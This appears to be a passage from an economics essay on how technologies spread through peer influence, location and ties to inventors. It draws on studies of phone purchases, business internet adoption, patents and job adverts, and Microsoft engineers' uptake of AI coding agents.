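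Friends' use of email could have mattered because email is more useful to people whose friends have it, which economists call a network externality. It could also have mattered because the internet of 1997 was hard to set up, and a friend who used it every day could explain what it was for and get the modem working. Only the help would apply much to AI, since a chatbot answers questions equally well for someone whose friends have never tried one. The importance of intensive users suggests that help played some part. Heavy prescribers likewise had more influence among the doctors Iyengar and colleagues studied.

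The households in this study chose their own friends and neighbourhoods, and control variables can only account for measured traits. Separating influence from homophily more convincingly requires an event that makes some of a person's friends buy for reasons unrelated to that person.

### Broken phones as an experiment

*Peer Effects in Product Adoption* (Bailey, Johnston and colleagues, 2022) used cases where people lost or broke their phones as a source of nearly random purchases. The data came from de-identified Facebook records, which showed who was friends with whom and which model of phone each person used to log in. A change of model revealed a new phone to within about a week. The main sample covers 81 million American users aged 18 to 65 over four weeks in May 2016, which the researchers chose because no major phone launch or shopping holiday fell near them. In a given week, just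 under 1% of these users bought a new phone, and the average user had three friends who did.

Suppose Maria and Joan have the same number of friends, with the same mix of ages and phones. One week a friend of Maria's breaks her phone and replaces it, while none of Joan's friends breaks a phone. If people in Maria's position are then more likely to buy a phone than people in Joan's, homophily cannot be the reason, because the two women's friends are alike and only chance determined whose friend broke a phone.

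To find the accidents, the researchers used Facebook, where people in 2016 often announced that they had lost or broken a phone, to explain why they were not answering calls. They classified a sample of public posts by hand and used it to train a neural network, which identified about 65,000 such posts a week. About 9% of the people who wrote one got a new phone that week, roughly ten times the usual rate. Many of the others presumably repaired the phone or put up with a cracked screen, and some had only a dead battery, which the network could misclassify as a broken phone.

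Some people are more likely than others to replace a broken phone at once. Users over 30 did so more often than younger ones, for example. A separate neural network therefore predicted each person's chance of replacing a lost phone, given their age, current phone and other characteristics. For each user i, the researchers added up these chances among the friends who had posted about a loss that week:

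z_i = Σ_j L_j r_j

Here L_j is 1 if friend j posted about a loss and 0 otherwise, and r_j is that friend's predicted chance of buying a replacement.

A user might have a high z because her friends are careless or announce everything in public, and users with such friends may differ from others in their own buying. The researchers therefore controlled for the number of friends who had posted about lost phones during the previous year, the number who posted publicly, and the average r_j among all the user's friends. The remaining variation in z came from which friends, out of a given set, happened to have an accident in a given week.

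The last step allows for the fact that most accidents do not lead to a purchase:

peer effect = (rise in the user's chance of buying per unit of z) / (rise in the number of friends buying per unit of z)

The numerator was 0.046 percentage points and the peer effect was 0.040, which implies a denominator of about 1.15. The denominator can exceed one because the count of friends' purchases covers two weeks, while r_j covers only one. Statisticians call a variable used in this way an instrument.

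One more friend with a new phone raised a user's chance of buying one in the following week by 0.040 percentage points, or about 4% of the usual rate. When a friend posted about a broken phone, that friend's chance of buying a new one rose by about 8 percentage points, which would have led to only about 3 extra purchases for every 100,000 people who had such a friend. A survey of a few thousand people could not have detected an effect this small. But each buyer has many friends, and Bailey and colleagues estimate that a purchase led to about 0.08 further purchases among them in the next week.

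Several checks support the assumption that the accidents were random. With the controls in place, z was unrelated to a user's own predicted chance of buying. Users were no more likely to buy in the weeks before a friend's accident, and there was no sign that friends tended to break their phones in the same week. The estimates barely changed when the researchers left out family members, who might share a two-for-one offer, or users who had seen phone advertisements on Facebook.

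The method also assumes that a friend's accident affects a user only through the replacement phone. This is less certain, because news of a broken phone could remind people that their own is old even if the friend buys nothing. A second comparison avoids this problem by looking at friends whose phones had just turned two years old, because some American carriers, mainly Verizon and Sprint, subsidised a new phone in return for a two-year contract. The estimate was 0.022 percentage points, too imprecise to rule out zero. The brands that users went on to buy provide better evidence.

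### What friends passed on

Users tended to buy the kind of phone that their friend had just bought, and the effect was largest for the least familiar brands. A reminder that phones break would not explain why users chose a particular brand.

| Friend's new phone | Rise in the user's chance of buying the same kind over 24 weeks | Average chance of buying that kind |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 0.34 points | 11.7% |
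| Samsung Galaxy | 0.66 points | 6.4% |
| Other brands | 1.23 points | 5.8% |

A friend's Galaxy also made a user more likely to buy one of the other brands, most of which ran on the same Android operating system, and less likely to buy an iPhone. People seem to have learned mostly about the friend's phone and a little about its operating system. If they had mainly wanted to keep up with their friends, the expensive iPhone should have had the largest effect. Network externalities may explain part of the pattern, since Apple's FaceTime video calls worked only between its own devices. But in simpler correlations that did not use the accidents, users were far more likely to choose the same model as their friend than another model of the same brand. The correlation also weakened as a model aged and information about it became easier to find elsewhere.

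Over four months, one friend's purchase raised a user's chance of buying a phone by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 14.8%. The effect then declined but did not reverse within ten months, so friends had caused additional purchases rather than just hastening planned ones. The longer-term figures include indirect influence, such as when a friend influences a mutual friend, who then influences the user.

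A friend among the user's closest 25 had more than twice the effect of a less close friend, and a friend in the same zip code had more than twice the effect of one who lived elsewhere. Bailey and colleagues infer that most of the influence occurred in person. Only about 2% of the people who posted about losing a phone later posted about buying one, so few friends could have learned of the purchase on Facebook.

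Influence also depended on who the friend was. Young people had more influence than older people, and people who had stopped at high school had more than those who had gone to college, even over friends with degrees. Friends from middle-income areas had more influence than those from rich or poor ones. People whose phones were less than a year old when they broke were also more influential, perhaps because they talked about phones more or because others trusted their judgement. By contrast, most groups were about equally easy to influence.

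The study measures peer exposure and does not identify phone developers. Still, its typical influential friend is young, lives nearby and has no special education or wealth, a description that fits few Apple engineers. This is some reason to doubt that a technology's developers are the contacts who most influence people's choice of consumer products.

The ordinary correlation between users' purchases and their friends', with detailed controls for age, education, location and current phone, was 0.032 percentage points per friend. This lies between the two estimates based on accidents and contracts, although homophily should have inflated it. Good controls may have removed most of the bias, which would be useful to other researchers who have no data on accidents such as broken phones. But the researchers mention that the correlation may instead have been too high for the population as a whole,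 while the accidents happened to affect unusually influential people, so that the two errors roughly cancelled out.

The phone study is much stronger evidence of contagion than the study of home computers, but it concerns a smaller decision. Everyone in the sample already used a phone to log in to Facebook, so friends affected when people replaced their phones and which ones they chose, not whether they took up mobile phones. The closest equivalent in AI would be switching from one chatbot to another. Trying to hand work to an AI agent for the first time would be more like buying a first computer.

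### Firms that went online and firms that reorganised around it

Businesses adopted the internet very quickly. Few had paid it any attention at the start of 1995, but by the end of 2000 most sizeable American workplaces had email and web browsing. Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein showed that only the simplest uses of the internet had spread almost evenly. A survey of adoption at that point would therefore have made the technology's spread look more even than it was.

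Their data came from Harte Hanks, a market-research company that interviewed businesses about their computers and sold the results to technology vendors. They used records on 86,879 commercial establishments (single sites, such as a factory or branch office) with more than 100 employees. Basic use meant email and browsing. An establishment counted as an advanced user if it had committed to at least two internet-based applications from a list that included purchasing, customer service, technical support and software that coordinates a firm's operations. These applications usually required a firm to change how it worked and to employ skilled people to run them.

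Average use across all firms is B × D, where breadth (B) is the share of firms that use a technology and depth (D) is the average use among those firms. For example, if 90% of firms are online in each of two counties, but online firms run an average of four internet applications in the first county and one in the second, average use is four times as high in the first. At the end of 2000, 8.9% of establishments in the average county were advanced users, compared with 21.6% in the top tenth of counties.

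In the 1990s many commentators expected the internet to help remote places most, since it gave them cheap contact with distant customers and suppliers. Others expected cities to lead because they had more skilled workers and more firms that could help. *City or Country*, an article by the three economists for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, examines whether the same establishment would be more likely to use the internet in Chicago than in Peoria, a much smaller city in Illinois. After controlling for industry, it found that cities had no lead in basic use, and if anything remote establishments were slightly more likely to adopt.

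Advanced internet use was more concentrated in cities, partly because cities had more of the industries that rely heavily on information technology, such as finance and electronics. But Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2003) point out in *How did Location Affect Adoption of the Commercial Internet?* that these industries are numerous and exist in many places, so some advanced use was widespread too. Among the biggest cities, the San Francisco Bay Area, Seattle, Denver and Houston had high rates. All four had many jobs in industries that used the internet intensively, so their high rates are weak evidence that it helped to be near the people who built the internet.

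City firms may have found advanced use easier because they could hire specialists and consultants locally or learn from other firms. In *Understanding the Inputs into Innovation*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2008) tested whether a firm's own resources could make up for the lack of these advantages. They found that a firm's own resources made more difference outside major cities than inside them, and that being in a city mattered less to firms with highly capable technical staff. Establishments adopted advanced uses faster if their parent firms employed many programmers at other sites, even when the establishments themselves had few.

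This is evidence of complementary investment, but we can infer little from it about contagion. A programmer at head office may well explain things to a branch manager over the phone, as a friend might, but the firm hired the programmer and can send her wherever it likes. Some city firms may also have learned from their neighbours, but the data do not record who knew whom. If advanced AI use follows the same pattern, a company far from any AI developer could catch up by hiring a few capable people, though it would have to compete for them with companies in San Francisco.

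The evidence on the two drugs suggests that contacts matter more for depth than for breadth. The internet data neither confirm nor refute this, but they do show that depth has its own requirements, which encouragement from friends could not have met.

### Where wages rose

In *The Internet and Local Wages*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012) asked which places gained from this investment. They found that between 1995 and 2000, advanced internet use was associated with substantial wage growth in only 6% of American counties, which were already rich, educated and populous and had many firms in computer-intensive industries. Elsewhere the two seemed unrelated. They called this a puzzle because the internet itself was widespread.

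An earlier version of the paper, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009), gives the figures in detail. It covers 2,743 counties, of which 163 had more than 150,000 people and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in computer-intensive industries. In outline, the three economists estimated

ln(W_2000 / W_1995) = αX + βA + φ(A × H)

W is the average wage that businesses in a county paid, A is the share of establishments with advanced use, and H is 1 for the 163 leading counties and 0 for the others. X is a set of controls such as population, education and migration. If φ is positive, advanced use was associated with more wage growth in the leading counties than elsewhere.

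Wages grew by an average of 28.6% in the leading counties and 20.5% in the rest. Advanced internet use accounted for 6.5 percentage points of the growth in the leading counties but only 0.21 points elsewhere, a difference that makes up more than half of the gap in wage growth. The leading counties had more advanced users, 13.5% of establishments on average, but this explains only a little of the difference in its contribution. The figures imply that 10 extra advanced users per 100 establishments were associated with almost 5 points of additional wage growth in a leading county and about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Personal computers per employee and the extent of basic internet use had no clear relationship with wages. For basic use, this may only be because nearly everyone had it, leaving little variation to study.

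The leading counties might have prospered in the late 1990s for other reasons, so the researchers tested whether advanced use in 2000 also predicted wage growth before firms could have adopted it. It did not predict growth between 1991 and 1995, and the relationship appeared in 1996, just as business use took off. The researchers also used programmers at a firm's other sites as an instrument, reasoning that those programmers made advanced use easier without otherwise affecting local pay. Together with other instruments, this gave broadly similar but noisier results. The timing also fits the dot-com boom, which would have raised pay in many of the same places, but the results held when the researchers left out Santa Clara, the center of Silicon Valley, or San Francisco.

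Wages are also an incomplete measure of the internet's effect on a place. Among metropolitan counties, advanced internet use was associated with higher wages where unemployment was low, but not where it was high or in the old industrial states. Firms in those places may have hired more skilled workers without having to raise pay. If so, the internet's benefits were less concentrated than the wage figures suggest. However, employment, like wages, grew faster with advanced use only in the leading counties.

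The results give mixed support to the fear of a separate Silicon Valley economy. The gains went to places that were already ahead, and basic internet access did little to spread them. But the 163 counties were home to 42% of Americans, and they included Boulder in Colorado, Fairfax in Virginia and Travis in Texas as well as the counties around San Francisco. People in many cities shared in the gains, though Forman and colleagues could not tell whether the money went mainly to computer specialists or to skilled workers in general, or how much of it went to landlords through higher rents.

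The leading counties kept their wage gains after the boom ended, although advanced use was not associated with faster wage growth there from 1999 to 2005. Harte Hanks cut back its survey after the dot-com crash, and nothing comparable replaced it, so the researchers could not measure whether firms in other counties later caught up in advanced use.

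## How technologies spread from the places that invent them

In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) studied more than a thousand technologies of different ages, from the personal computer to the self-driving car. They examined where inventors developed each one and how long employers elsewhere took to start hiring people to work with it.

### From patents to job advertisements

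The researchers searched the text of about three million patents that American inventors applied for between 1976 and 2014. They looked for two-word phrases, such as "cloud computing", that appeared in heavily cited patents but not in a large sample of English written before 1970. Many of these phrases named problems ("greenhouse gases") or management concerns ("performance metrics") instead of inventions. To remove these, the researchers looked up each phrase in Wikipedia and kept it only if the article had section headings typical of articles on technologies, such as "applications" or "types". This left 1,286 technologies. Assistants who sorted a sample by hand agreed with the filter 73% of the time, so the list contains some errors, but removing the ones the researchers could find hardly changed the main results.

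A technology's emergence year is the year in which patents mentioning it began a sustained rise. Its pioneer locations are the leading urban areas that together produced at least half of those patents over the next ten years. Machine learning emerged in the early 1990s by this measure, and its pioneer locations are New York (24% of early patents), Seattle (13%), San Jose (12%) and San Francisco (9%). The pioneer locations for hybrid-electric vehicles are Detroit, Ann Arbor and Indianapolis.

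To judge which technologies mattered to business, the researchers searched transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies discuss results with investors. Each of the 276 leading technologies came up in more than 100 calls. They then searched about 200 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and found 51 million that mentioned a technology on the list.

Most inventing happens in a few places. Silicon Valley accounts for 28.7% of the pioneer locations of the 276 leading technologies, and the big cities between Boston and Washington account for another 27.6%. Five urban areas produced 42.1% of the patents that mention these technologies, while the five areas with the most college graduates have only 22.5% of the country's total.

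To follow the jobs, Kalyani and colleagues gave each urban area a score for each technology:

score = (area's share of the technology's job advertisements) / (area's share of all job advertisements)

An area's score for a technology is its share of the advertisements that mention the technology divided by its share of all advertisements. An area with 2% of all advertisements but 6% of those that mention touch screens scores 3. If a technology had spread evenly, every area would score 1. The researchers measured unevenness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores across 917 urban areas divided by their mean. When they followed each technology over time, the coefficient started at 8.27 in the year the technology emerged and fell by 0.153 a year. At that rate it would reach zero after 54 years. When they compared older with newer technologies among the 276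 leading ones, the estimated time to reach zero was 82 years.

Both figures extend a straight line well past the evidence, since the advertisements cover only ten years and few of the technologies were much more than 30 years old. A safer estimate is that unevenness falls by nearly a fifth in the first decade. The estimates may also understate how fast the technologies spread. Employers stop mentioning a technology once everybody has it, as they did long ago with electricity, and the advertisements that still mention it are probably for specialists, who tend to work in fewer places.

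### Which jobs stay near the inventors

In the year a leading technology emerges, its pioneer locations score about 1.1 points higher than other areas, equivalent to slightly more than one extra even share of the jobs. This advantage shrinks over time and would disappear after 34 years. The estimate adjusts for each area's usual level of technology hiring, so San Jose's tendency to hire for every new technology does not inflate it.

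Across all the technologies, the places that invent them keep their advantage longer in skilled work. In occupations where more than 60% of workers have a degree, the advantage would take 45 years to disappear, compared with 31 years in occupations where fewer than 30% do. Part of the reason is that research, development and production spread more slowly than use. The unevenness of development and production jobs falls by 1.4% a year, and that of jobs using the technology by 3.6%. Stanford HAI, a research institute, gives the example of smartphones in its summary of the project. Early on, many of the jobs were for engineers and scientists in Silicon Valley, but later ones involved selling, repairing and customising phones all over the country.

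Jobs that only use a technology are more informative here because, if being near developers helps people use what they build, these jobs should at first be more common near the inventors. They are: pioneer locations initially score about 1.6 points higher for them, an advantage that would take about 52 years to fade. However, part of this advantage comes from misclassified jobs. The researchers classed a job advertisement as development or production if a phrase such as "to design" appeared within 15 words of the technology's name. When they checked by hand, they found that this rule had misclassified more than a third of the development and production jobs as jobs that only use the technology.

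A city may also have many users of a technology for the same reason that it has inventors. Detroit has jobs involving hybrid vehicles because it makes cars, and it would have them even if its engineers never spoke to anyone outside their laboratories. Controlling for Detroit's usual level of technology hiring does not remove this advantage, because it is specific to one kind of technology. The job data also do not record who knows whom.

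New technologies seem to spread more easily across places than across occupations. Unevenness falls by 1.8% a year across urban areas and by 1.6% across firms, but by only 0.7% across occupations. Across industries it falls by 0.4%, which is too little to distinguish from no change. A new tool may therefore reach programmers in a distant city before it reaches nearby accountants, though Kalyani and colleagues did not test that comparison directly.

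### Distance from earlier users

Countries differ far more than American cities do, and some of them waited decades for technologies that others already had. Comin, Dmitriev and Rossi-Hansberg (2013), in *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology*, tested whether a country adopts more slowly when it is far from the places where a technology is already spreading. Their data cover 20 technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and the internet, in 161 countries. For country c in year t they calculated

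D_ct = Σ_k d_ck x_kt

Here d_ck is the distance to country k in thousands of kilometres, and x_kt is the logarithm of that country's adoption per person. D rises faster when a technology is taking off in distant countries than in nearby ones. The researchers controlled for each country's own income, its permanent features, the worldwide trend in each technology, and a sum like D that used other countries' incomes instead of their adoption. With these controls, a one standard deviation decrease in D was associated with an increase in adoption of 17% of a standard deviation.

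D is a national version of peer exposure, since it depends on where the users are. A country next to heavy users of a technology scores well even if the inventors live on another continent, so the result provides little evidence about developer ties.

Neighbouring countries also share trading partners, languages and much else that could make them adopt technologies at similar times. Comin and colleagues say that they cannot rule this out. Their best counterargument is that the ranking of countries by growth in adoption changes from one technology to another, so any hidden cause would have to favour different countries for different technologies. Among early adopters, the average correlation between these rankings is only 0.19. Australia, for example, was slow to expand air freight and tractors but fast to expand railways, which also grew quickly in Japan and Sri Lanka.

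The researchers estimate that distance from north to south slowed adoption four to six times as much as distance from east to west, a difference that is hard to explain by distance alone. The biologist Jared Diamond had proposed such a pattern for crops, which do best in a familiar climate, but a telephone works equally well at any latitude. The researchers speculate that farming long ago created trade routes and networks along lines of latitude, and that later technologies followed them. If so, the measured effect of distance partly reflects old connections between people.

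They also built a model in which people meet at random and adopt a technology as soon as they meet someone who has it. The chance of a meeting falls with distance d as e^(−δd). For the median technology, δ is 1.31 per thousand kilometres, so each extra 1,000 km lowers the chance by 73% (e^(−1.31) = 0.27). For the internet, the drop is about 28%. They estimated δ by fitting the model to the pattern of adoption, not by counting meetings, so the estimates are only as good as the model's assumption that technologies spread by contact.

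The model predicts that distance will matter less as a technology matures, because people need to learn about a technology only once, whereas goods have to be transported every time. The effect of distance did weaken for 19 of the 20 technologies among 15 early-adopting countries, and for 13 of the 20 in the full sample. This is only limited support for the model, because the falling-cost model described earlier could produce the same result. If nearby countries gained similar benefits from a technology, they would adopt it at similar times, and the differences in adoption would shrink as the rest of the world followed.

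### Researchers and their countries of origin

The best evidence on links to the inventors themselves comes from migration. In *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion*, Kerr (2008) compared the names on American patents with a database of ethnic names to estimate the size of each ethnic research community in the United States. Patents list the earlier patents they build on, so they record who learned from whom. Kerr found that knowledge passed from the United States to other countries along ethnic lines. When a country's scientific links to the United States grew by 10%, its manufacturing output was 1% to 3% higher.

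The cause could run the other way, since a country with thriving factories may train more engineers and send more of them to America. Kerr therefore used changes in American immigration quotas, which let in more researchers from some countries for reasons that had little to do with those countries' industries. Kerr still found evidence that the researchers affected their home countries.

This is better evidence that ties to developers matter than anything in the American job data, but it has limits. A name indicates a researcher's likely origin, but not whom they talk to. Using shared ancestry to study farmers near experiment stations had the same weakness. New quotas might also have increased trade and investment between the two countries, or the number of trained people who later went home. And an inventor who cites another already has a laboratory and the skill to use it. Kerr's findings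 suggest that ties to developers help people who can build on the work, but it is unclear whether they do much for an office worker choosing software.

### Late starts and low ceilings

How much a head start harms later adopters depends on whether they lag by a few years or never use the technology as much. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured both for 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. In most countries, the use of a technology followed roughly the same curve over time. A late start shifted the curve to the right, and less intensive use shifted it down.

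Technologies took an average of 42 years after their invention to reach a country. Countries outside the West used the technologies they had adopted only 47% as intensively as Western countries did. Over two centuries, the delays shrank, most of all in poor countries, but the gap in intensity of use between Western and other countries grew.

The average Western income was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. According to Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technologies spread account for about 75% of that increase. Technologies' late arrival outside the West explains much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains much of it in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why intensity of use diverged, but they mention some obstacles that knowing an inventor would not remove, such as scarce credit, a lack of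 complements such as roads for cars, and interest groups that use politics to restrict a technology.

The latest figures come from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo that extended the data to 31 technologies. It found that the delay had fallen from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000. Developing economies still used technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones, but the gap showed signs of closing for the newest technologies.

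A small calculation shows how differently a late start and a low ceiling turn out. Suppose that two groups follow logistic curves with a growth rate of 1 a year, and that the second group is two years behind. If t is the number of years since half of the first group had adopted, then

x₁(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

x₂(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(t − 2)))

K is again the ceiling, and the table compares one of 100% with one of 60%.

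| Year t | First group | Second group, K = 100% | Gap in points | Second group, K = 60% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 38 | 7% | 43 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 16% | 57 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 38 | 30% | 58 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 22 | 44% | 51 |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 4 | 57% | 42 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 60% | 40 |

If both groups eventually reach 100% adoption, the gap between them peaks at 46 points and falls to 4 points four years later. If the second group stops at 60%, a 40-point gap remains permanently.

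A survey that finds adoption in one place about 40 points behind another could reflect either a temporary lag or a lasting gap. The level of adoption in the leading place helps distinguish the two. If only half the people there have adopted the technology, the gap may soon close, but if nearly all have, the other place probably faces an obstacle that time alone will not remove. Present differences in AI use between places could likewise be temporary or lasting.

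The peak also depends on how fast the technology spreads. For a growth rate b, a delay of L years and equal ceilings,

largest gap = (e^(bL/2) − 1) / (e^(bL/2) + 1)

With b = 1 and L = 2, this gives the 46 points in the table. Hybrid corn spread more slowly in the two Iowa communities, at a growth rate of about 0.6, and at that rate the same delay gives 29 points. When a technology spreads quickly, a short delay between groups can therefore produce a large gap, but the gap will also close sooner.

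### When new tools keep arriving

Even if the adoption gap closes for every technology, it can be permanent in effect if new technologies keep reopening it. Suppose a useful new tool appears every four years and everyone eventually adopts it, but one group always does so two years after another. The later group catches up on each tool, then falls behind again two years later when the next one appears.

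The size of the lasting gap is easy to work out. With a delay of L years, each member of the second group loses an average of L years of use per tool, whatever the shape of the curve. If a tool arrives every T years, then at any moment

average number of tools behind = L / T

In this example, the second group is half a tool behind on average. With the logistic curves above, this figure stays between 0.45 and 0.55, although the gap for each tool rises to 46 points and then disappears. If a new tool arrived every year, the second group would always be about two tools behind, without being any slower to adopt.

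The income gap this delay creates depends on how much the tools add to income. If they make both groups' incomes grow at a rate g a year, with the second group L years behind, the first group's income is (1 + g)^L times the second's. At 2% growth, a two-year delay leaves the first group's income 4% higher. At the 50% growth that Amodei imagined for a Silicon Valley that had separated from everyone else, the same delay would leave it 2.25 times as high. The ratio would stay constant because both groups' incomes would grow equally fast. It would rise only if the delay lengthened or the second group got less out of each tool.

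The calculation also assumes that the same group leads every time. Comin and colleagues found that the speed at which countries adopt one technology is only weakly correlated with the speed at which they adopt others, which counts against this assumption, although earlier work that they cite found much more stable rankings by level of use. The assumption looks more realistic within the United States, where more than half of the pioneer locations of the leading technologies are in Silicon Valley and the north-eastern cities. Those places hire first for one new technology after another, and the wage gains from advanced internet use also went to counties that were already rich.

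Countries that get a technology late can sometimes overtake earlier adopters by skipping an older tool. According to WIPO's *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, countries outside the advanced group use 4G mobile networks 35% more intensively than advanced economies do, after allowing for their later start. Many of them had few landlines, so a mobile phone was probably more useful there than where most homes already had a landline and fixed internet.

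## Coding agents at Microsoft and other tests of peer influence on AI use

Job advertisements show where employers want workers who can use a new technology, but not who learned from whom. Microsoft's own records come closer because they show which engineers open an AI tool and on what day, who reviews whose code, and who reports to which manager. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, used these records to follow tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as coding agents spread among them. Everyone in the study had the same employer, and everyone in its adoption analysis could use the same tool without paying for it. Differences in income and access, which confuse most comparisons between cities, therefore explain little of the difference in adoption among these engineers.

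The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, the maker of the tool whose adoption they studied. They acknowledge that this may have shaped their questions and interpretation.

### Who could have adopted

In early 2026 Microsoft's engineers had two approved command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Only certain divisions and individuals had access to Claude Code, so the adoption analysis covers only Copilot CLI. The researchers started with every employee whose job title was software engineer. They then excluded two large divisions with broad access to Claude Code and anyone else who had ever held a licence for it, because these people were choosing between two agents rather than deciding whether to try their first. They also excluded anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January 2026.

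The result is a full list of people who could have adopted the tool but had not yet done so, which is rare in AI research. Studies that detect AI use from traces in public code cannot distinguish a programmer who avoids AI from one whose use leaves no trace. The observation period ended on 29 April, shortly before Microsoft announced it would withdraw Claude Code from most engineers and move them to Copilot CLI. After the announcement, an engineer's first use might have reflected the company's decision more than a colleague's example.

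For several years, these engineers had already had access to other versions of GitHub Copilot, which complete code and answer questions inside a programmer's editor. The study is about the move from using an AI assistant to using an agent, and its results may not apply to people who have never used AI.

### Measuring exposure week by week

For each week, the researchers compared the engineers who had never opened Copilot CLI and asked which of them did so for the first time. Once an engineer had opened it, she dropped out of the comparison. In outline, their model is

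ln(P_iw / (1 − P_iw)) = α_w + γ_g + βX_i + δS_iw

P_iw is the chance that engineer i tries the tool in week w, given that she has not tried it before. Each week has its own constant, α_w, which accounts for holidays, company-wide announcements and the momentum of the launch. Each broad division g has a constant, γ_g, in case some divisions promoted the tool harder than others. X_i contains the engineer's seniority, her years at Microsoft, how much code she had been producing and how often she had used Copilot in her editor. S_iw contains three measures of how many people around her had used Copilot CLI in the previous 14 days.

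One measure is the share of an engineer's reviewers who had used the tool. A colleague normally reads and comments on a change before it enters a shared codebase, and the researchers counted people as reviewers if they had exchanged at least three such reviews with the engineer in the 13 weeks before the study. Another measure is the share of users among engineers under the same skip-level manager (her manager's manager). Both are peer exposure as defined earlier, with equal weight for every contact. The last measure records only whether her direct manager had used the tool.

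The researchers sensibly chose the reviewers from records that predate the study, because AI can change who works with whom. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports a field experiment on this effect. If the researchers had instead counted reviews exchanged during the rollout, some engineers might have appeared to follow colleagues they had met through using the tool.

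### The odds of a first try

All three measures predicted first use. An engineer had 54% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI that week if at least a quarter of her reviewers had used it than if none had. Her odds were 82% higher if her direct manager used it, and 216% higher if more than a quarter of the engineers under her skip-level manager used it.

These are changes in odds, which are not the same as changes in probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If an engineer's chance of trying the tool in a given week is p and something multiplies her odds by k, her new chance is

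p′ = kp / (1 − p + kp)

A rise of 216% means that k is 3.16. For illustration, the table gives an engineer with no exposure a 3% chance of trying the tool each week. The last column shows an engineer's chance of having tried it within 16 weeks, about the length of the study, if her exposure stayed the same.

| Who had used the tool in the previous 14 days | Change in odds | Chance of first use in a week | Chance of first use within 16 weeks |
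|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody around her | none | 3.0% | 39% |
| At least a quarter of her reviewers | +54% | 4.5% | 53% |
| Her direct manager | +82% | 5.3% | 58% |
| Over a quarter of engineers under her skip-level manager | +216% | 8.9% | 78% |

Odds and probabilities rise almost in proportion only when the starting chance is low. If the weekly chance were 30%, the same 216% rise in odds would lift it to 58%, less than double. The three associations also multiply in the model, so an engineer with the highest exposure on every measure would have nearly nine times the odds of an unexposed one, or a weekly chance of about 21% in the earlier example.

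Familiarity with AI also predicted adoption, though less strongly than the skip-level group did. Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor on at least 60 days in the 13 weeks before the study had 83% higher odds of trying the agent than those who had not used Copilot at all. The most productive programmers had 34% higher odds than those who had recently produced no code for review. Seniority and length of service made little difference. Amodei had described programmers as socially and technically close to AI developers. In this study, social surroundings and technical habits each predicted adoption when the model included both.

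### Influence, shared work or instructions

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* states in its summary that first use "spread primarily through social networks". This claim is stronger than the evidence allows because, as the researchers acknowledge in their discussion of limitations, they cannot separate peer influence from homophily.

Unlike the tetracycline result, the Microsoft result does hold when people are compared at the same point in time. Engineers with more exposure were more likely to try the tool than others in the same broad division in the same week, which a company-wide email or a general improvement in the product cannot explain. Exposure was also measured over the previous two weeks, so an engineer's first use cannot have caused her colleagues' earlier use.

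The model has no constants for teams, so an event within a single team would show up as an association between colleagues. The team might hold a training session, start a project that suits an agent, or hear from its director that everyone should experiment.

The pattern across the three measures gives some reason to suspect such causes. Reviewers have the most direct contact, since they read and discuss each other's code. If people mainly took up the agent because a colleague had shown them how to use it, one would expect reviewers to matter most. Yet the association is far larger among engineers under the same skip-level manager, who may never have spoken to each other. These engineers share a senior manager, and probably a product and a budget too.

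Encouragement from superiors could therefore explain part of the 216%. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots were much more widely used in Danish workplaces that encouraged them. The association with the direct manager is ambiguous for the same reason. As Murphy-Hill and colleagues recognise, an engineer may copy a manager who gets good results from the agent, or may simply be following an instruction. The experiment in *Would I regret being different?* (2025) separates a superior's example from that of colleagues by randomly varying which of them usually consults an AI tool in an imagined office. But it concerns attitudes towards a fictional employee, and people may act differently when their own manager is watching.

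Shared work could explain another part, through the same reflection problem. The model controls for how much code an engineer produces but not for what kind. Suppose agents handle web services well and old device drivers badly. Many engineers in a group that builds web services will then adopt agents, and the group's adoption rate will be a better indicator of the kind of work an engineer does than her own count of code changes.

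Some of the difference between reviewers and the skip-level group may be due to how use was measured. An engineer with four reviewers reaches the top category when one of them tries the tool. In a skip-level group of 40, ten people must try it, which is a much better sign that the tool is catching on. An engineer's reviewers may also include people in the divisions that had Claude Code. A reviewer who used Claude Code every day and talked about it, but never opened Copilot CLI, would count as a non-user. Both problems would tend to weaken the measured association with reviewers, so its smaller size does not show that direct contact is unimportant.

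A better test would use reviewers who report to a different senior manager, because they share code with the engineer but not her budget, training sessions or director's enthusiasm. If their use still predicted hers within the same week, contagion would be a more likely explanation. An even stronger test would use an event that led some reviewers to adopt the agents for reasons unrelated to their work, just as broken phones led some Facebook users to buy new ones.

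The survey that accompanied the study covered how people's work had changed and drew 609 responses, all from people who had attended an internal event on coding agents. Some said they now built tools and wrote documentation for their teams, which the researchers suggest may reinforce adoption among colleagues. This is plausible, but the responses do not show that colleagues took up the agent as a result.

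### Trying the agent and sticking with it

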